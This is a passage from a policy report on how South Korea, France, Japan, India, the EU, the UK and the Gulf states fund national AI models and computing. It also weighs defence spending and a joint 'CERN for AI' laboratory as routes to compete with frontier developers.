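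By then the original goal had become much harder to reach. South Korean officials concluded that Anthropic's Mythos, previewed in April 2026, had moved the competition into a different phase. In October they announced a second project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). It aims to compete with the best Chinese open-weight models, which are some months behind the frontier.

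Unlike the contest, which gave support for free, the new project will have the government buy shares, possibly through a new company that brings the country's leading developers together. The government will also concentrate its chips in one place. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said the contestants had told him that competing at the frontier would require this. Private partners must match the public investment.

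About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and 800 billion won would buy training data. The first sum works out to about $290,000 per chip, far more than a chip alone should cost, so it presumably also covers servers, buildings or several years of operation.

Some Korean experts doubt that the country needs both projects. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the contest's winners with few users. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define "frontier", because next year's frontier will be different (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The ministry replies that the contest will now focus on models for particular industries.

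South Korea is increasing public funding for AI. On 2 December the National Assembly passed a 2027 budget that gives the science ministry 9.4 trillion won for AI, including 4.6 trillion for chips, data and training people, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The government had proposed spending 21.3 trillion won ($16 billion) on AI and semiconductors across all ministries, nearly double the 2026 amount, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. A separate fund combining state and private money had supplied AI companies with more than 8 trillion won by November and plans to supply over 10 trillion more in 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Public Growth Fund to invest over 10 trillion won in AI-related sectors*.

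### Mistral and the French state

France has relied on a private company, Mistral, in which the state is one of many investors. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names Samsung as the lead investor. Public or partly public investors included the French state bank Bpifrance, Luxembourg and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up with private partners.

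The round greatly increased Mistral's funding, but its rivals have raised much more. By March 2026 Mistral had raised a total of $2.9 billion, compared with $59 billion for Anthropic and $180 billion for OpenAI, according to XYZ.pl's *Francuski startup AI Mistral zdobył 830 milionów dolarów finansowania dłużnego*. Mistral expects annual recurring revenue of more than $1 billion this year, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*. That is close to Epoch AI's estimates for DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models are stronger, so low revenue alone does not explain why Mistral is behind.

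Mistral is also becoming a cloud company. It borrowed €723 million from seven banks, including Bpifrance, for a 44-megawatt data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips, according to Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure*. These chips would equal about 48,000 H100s, or 4 percent of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Mistral wants 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by the end of 2027. It also plans to build a 1.4-gigawatt campus in France with Nvidia and the Emirati fund MGX before 2030, according to IO+'s *Why Mistral's $830M raise is a win for European autonomy* (2026).

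Mistral is only partly independent of the United States. Microsoft has agreed to use part of Mistral's European computing capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, and the chips come from an American supplier, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). An American export order could stop Mistral from buying new chips, but European customers could keep running the models they had already downloaded. This gives customers who want a European supplier real protection, even if the models are not the best available.

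### National models in Japan and India

Japan's economy ministry has subsidised computing for domestic model developers since 2024. In December 2025 Japanese media reported a much larger plan, which would give about 1 trillion yen (then about $6.5 billion) over five years to a new company formed by SoftBank, Preferred Networks and others. The company would first aim to build a model with a trillion parameters, about half the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Developers have used the earlier subsidies to build useful Japanese-language models, but the largest of them, Rakuten AI 3.0, was built on DeepSeek's V3.

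India approved its national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, in 2024, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. The programme offers start-ups and researchers about 38,000 chips at a subsidised price of less than a dollar an hour. It also lent the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100 chips for six months to train an Indian model. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models for Indian languages with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

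Sarvam's six months on 4,096 chips comes to about 18 million chip-hours, more than six times what DeepSeek used for the final training run of V3. Sarvam may not have used all of that time for one model, but the comparison suggests that India's shortage of experienced researchers matters as much as its shortage of chips, at least for models somewhat behind the frontier. Sarvam's work gives India engineers who have trained a large model from scratch, which buying access to a foreign model would not.

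### Europe's AI gigafactories

The European Union (EU) has concentrated on computing. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a plan for AI "gigafactories" in February 2025, and the call for bids opened on 30 July 2026. The EU wants up to four medium-sized data centres with at least 75,000 AI chips each and up to three large ones with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

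Groups of companies and public bodies will build and run the EU's AI gigafactories. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing organisation, and 18 member states will then buy computing time from these groups, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Each group will therefore have one guaranteed customer but must find others for the rest of its capacity.

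The EU's plan to build AI gigafactories has a headline value of €30 billion, of which at least €20 billion should come from private investors. These totals follow from the maximum EU contribution to each site, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

| Type of site | Number | EU money per site, first phase | EU money per site, second phase | Total for all sites |
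| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | up to 4 | €100 million | €400 million | €2 billion |
| Large | up to 3 | €200 million | €800 million | €3 billion |
| All | up to 7 | €1 billion combined | €4 billion combined | €5 billion |

Member states are expected to match the EU's €5 billion, which would bring the public total to €10 billion. But only €1 billion of the EU's share, for the first phase, is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments have not yet agreed.

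The European Commission expected four or five proposals for AI gigafactories in 2025 and received 77, covering 60 locations. But by 22 October 2026 nobody had submitted a formal bid, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). EuroHPC has since moved the deadline for medium-sized sites from 12 November to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to complete their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for large sites moved first to 3 December and then to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

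Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the November delay "very regrettable" but said countries had asked for it. She hopes the projects can start within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).

Three participants in the application process said the industry was growing sceptical of the business model, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Industry experts worry mainly that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. Public money also covers only the chips, so builders must pay for the buildings, electricity and staff. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but is wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

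The technical rules add to the problem by requiring a gigafactory to divide its capacity equally between training models and running them. Industry experts estimate that about 30 percent of current demand is for training and 70 percent for running models. If a site with 100,000 chips had enough customers to fill all of them in those proportions, it would have to reserve 50,000 for training but could rent out only 30,000 of those, leaving 20,000 idle while other customers waited. China's idle data centres had a similar cause.

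A single large gigafactory could still provide substantial computing power. One with 100,000 chips like Nvidia's B300 would equal about 350,000 H100s, nearly a third of Colossus 2 today. But if companies sign contracts in 2027 and take the full 18 months allowed before operations begin, no site will open before mid-2028. The largest company site has been doubling in capacity every seven months. If that continued, the new European site would open with only about a twentieth of the largest one's capacity, or perhaps a tenth with newer chips.

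### Public computers that already work

Older European programmes have delivered more. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, ranked fifth on the Top500 list in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second machine of its class, Alice Recoque, is due in France in 2027. Researchers from every field share JUPITER, and even its full computing power is only about 2 percent of Colossus 2's.

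The United Kingdom opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in July 2025. It cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. The government has promised to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, which would bring the total to the equivalent of roughly 110,000 H100s. It has also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies and research.

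Britain's most distinctive investment is in testing. Its AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 with £100 million, examines American developers' frontier models, often before release. This gives the government knowledge that few others have, at a small fraction of the cost of training a competing model. But testing models does not guarantee access to them, and British users lost access to Anthropic's newest models along with everyone else in June 2026.

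### What these sums can buy

Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, or $600 million a day. The table shows how long Amazon would take to spend each programme's budget at that rate. Most of the programmes last several years.

| Programme | Approximate value | Amazon's spending time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU gigafactories, including hoped-for private money | $35 billion | 8 weeks |
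| Japan's planned model company | $6.5 billion | 11 days |
| South Korea's frontier project | $3.5 billion | 6 days |
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.25 billion | 2 days |
| EU gigafactories, firm EU money only | $1.2 billion | 2 days |
| UK Sovereign AI Unit | $0.7 billion | 1 day |

Amazon also builds warehouses and rents computing to thousands of customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in frontier AI. It is more useful to look at what a budget can achieve. Nvidia's published figures imply that a Vera Rubin chip does about eight times as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100. South Korea's 10,000 chips would then equal about 80,000 H100s, almost the same as Huawei's Horinger site.

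At the speed assumed earlier for H100s, such a cluster could do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ calculations in three months. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so South Korea could do a training run about 75 times as large. That should be enough for a strong open-weight model if the engineers and data are good. But a run that large would leave little computing power for the many smaller experiments that frontier developers do first, or for serving millions of users afterwards.

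The other programmes can pay for useful things that need less computing:

- models for languages and laws that large developers neglect
- secure machines on which ministries can run open-weight models
- experts who can test foreign models before hospitals or armies rely on them
- engineers with experience of training, who could help if foreign access ended

These are reasons to spend public money even if the result never reaches the frontier. But a government that promised a world-leading model will struggle to defend the spending on these grounds if its model ranks tenth.

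### The case for growing AI through defence

Katja Bego, a researcher at Chatham House, thinks military spending could help smaller powers catch up. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, she argues that European and Asian governments are rearming while losing confidence in foreign technology. EU countries spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double what they spent a decade earlier, and a growing share goes to new technology such as AI.

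She argues that defence contracts give start-ups a large customer at home, so fewer of them have to move to the United States for money. Engineers and investors gather around these companies, as they did in Silicon Valley during the Cold War. Some engineers then start civilian companies, and people find civilian uses for some military inventions. She adds that countries at war or close to it can test products in real conditions. Ukraine's drone makers improve their systems at the front, and Israel ranks seventh in one index of national AI industries although its economy ranks 29th.

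Governments may also pay more or accept lower quality to buy from a supplier they trust, which Bego calls a "sovereignty premium". Orders for the European satellite company Eutelsat grew in 2025 after Washington threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, although Starlink's network was more advanced. If many governments buy AI this way, she expects several politically aligned blocs to develop, each with its own suppliers. A fall in AI share prices could speed this up by shifting attention from expensive frontier models to cheaper open ones.

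Bego calls her conclusions speculative and does not claim that defence money will produce the most advanced models. Her position is more modest than that of Oliveira and colleagues, who call military integration decisive. She separates the race to build frontier AI from the races to spread AI and to find uses for it, and thinks smaller countries have better chances in the last two.

### What defence money has produced so far

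Helsing, a German company founded in 2021, is the best-known European example. It makes strike drones and software for fighter aircraft, and raised €600 million in 2025 at a valuation of about €12 billion. Tekever, a Portuguese company, makes surveillance drones that Ukraine has used in its war with Russia. Both grew quickly because European governments wanted their products, which supports the first step of Bego's argument.

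Neither company develops a general-purpose frontier model or needs one for most of its work. A drone that must recognise a vehicle while an enemy jams its radio needs a small, fast model that runs on the drone itself. In February 2025 Helsing partnered with Mistral to develop models that combine images, language and actions. The defence company went to a civilian developer for general AI, whereas Bego hopes for spillover from defence to civilian AI.

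No country has yet produced a frontier model through defence spending, not even Israel or South Korea, Bego's best examples of close ties between the armed forces and technology companies. South Korea's strongest models come from electronics, telephone and software companies. One reason is that defence start-ups raise much less money. Those in America and Europe together raised $7.7 billion of venture capital between January and October 2025, less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares.

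It may be too early to judge the increase in European spending, because most of it began after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The historical evidence is mixed. American research contracts in the Second World War created local clusters that lasted for decades, but Fieldhouse and Mertens found that defence research had little effect on productivity within 15 years. Europe can expect to have better drones long before it has a rival to OpenAI.

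Bego acknowledges that incompatible national systems are a further risk. European armies have had this problem with tanks. In 2017 the European Commission cited a count of 17 types of main battle tank in the EU, compared with one in the United States. Each type needs its own spare parts, training and repairs. With AI, one country's drones might be unable to send targets to a neighbour's command system, or each army might have to pay separately to test similar software.

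Common standards would reduce the cost without requiring everyone to buy from the same company. Armies could agree on data formats, how systems exchange messages, and common tests. Governments often resist this because national standards protect national suppliers. The more they justify AI spending by the jobs it creates at home, the more they will resist.

### The Gulf states' bargain for chips

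The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, land and cheap energy, which American technology companies want. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates agreed on a campus in Abu Dhabi with up to five gigawatts of data centres. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt, with OpenAI as a partner. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

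In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Each allowance equals about 120,000 H100s, 50% more than South Korea's planned cluster. Bargaining has been a faster way to get computing power than Europe's public programme.

It has done less to make the Gulf independent of the United States. Washington can refuse the next chip export licence, and American companies expect to use much of the computing capacity in Abu Dhabi. G42 also had to give up its Chinese investments and replace Huawei's equipment to win American trust. The region's own models are respectable but behind the frontier. Falcon, from an Abu Dhabi research institute, briefly led a ranking of open-weight models in 2023. K2 Think, which another Abu Dhabi institution released in 2025, builds on Alibaba's Qwen model.

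### Bargaining with a scarce input

Other countries control goods that every AI developer needs. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes lithography machines, South Korea has two of the world's three largest memory-chip makers, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals used in chip factories. In principle, each could demand guaranteed access to models or chips in return for reliable supply.

In 2019, Japan restricted exports of three chip materials to South Korea during a political dispute. South Korean manufacturers kept their factories running, found other suppliers and helped domestic ones expand, while some Japanese exporters lost business. Japan removed the restrictions in 2023. A threat to cut supplies therefore works best if the country making it never has to carry it out, because the customer starts looking for alternatives as soon as the country acts on it.

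ASML's machines are much harder to replace than chemicals. But the Netherlands does not fully control them, because ASML makes their light sources in San Diego and the US government has pressed the Dutch since 2019 not to sell the most advanced machines to China. The sales restrictions led China to fund its own version, and Bego notes that Reuters reported significant progress on it in December 2025.

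Milder bargains look more promising. For example, South Korea could offer American developers long-term contracts for memory chips in exchange for a promise of equal access to new models. A developer that broke the promise could lose its contract. The agreement would also have to include the US government, because an American export order would override the developer's promise.

### Proposals for a joint frontier laboratory

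Several countries could also fund a frontier laboratory together. The usual precedent is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, whose members share machines that none of them could easily afford alone. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a "CERN for AI" that would cost roughly €30–35 billion over its first three years. It would develop advanced models and work on making them safe and trustworthy.

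The laboratory would be expensive but possible to fund. At $12–14 billion a year, it would cost about 6 percent of what Amazon invests, and slightly less than the $16 billion DeepSeek raised in its second funding round. The Japanese, South Korean, Indian and British programmes in the table, plus the EU's firm gigafactory money, total about $13 billion, which would cover roughly the first year if governments gave up their separate projects.

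Each country wants the data centre, the jobs and the contracts on its own territory, but a laboratory that spread its chips across ten countries to satisfy them all would find it hard to train one large model. Telia's proposed gigafactory, which already covers sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, could run models close to their users and survive a local power failure, but it is poorly suited to a single large training run.

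Members of a joint AI laboratory would also have to agree on who leads it. France and Germany have argued for years over which company should control their joint fighter aircraft. The laboratory's director would need to be able to hire people at market salaries, cancel weak projects and buy chips without asking every finance ministry. Governments rarely give an international body that much freedom with their money.

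Speed is the hardest objection to answer. CERN's members approved its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994 and first switched it on in 2008. Airbus, the other common comparison, began in 1970 and first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. Both succeeded because particle physics and aircraft design change slowly enough for a patient organisation to catch up. In AI, a model can fall behind within months. The gigafactory programme began with a speech, and 22 months later its deadline is still changing, whereas xAI built its first large data centre in Memphis in about four months.

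A smaller group could move faster. South Korea's planned company would test the idea within one country, where a single government can settle disputes. If it produces a strong model by 2028, Japan or European countries could buy shares in it or copy its structure. Samsung, a South Korean company, has already invested in the European developer Mistral without any treaty.

A joint laboratory would still have to decide who controls the finished model. If the only copy were in France, a future French government could cut off the other members, just as Washington cut off its allies. Each member could instead hold a full copy of the weights and enough chips to run the model. That would protect every member from being cut off, but each extra copy would give thieves another place to steal the model from.
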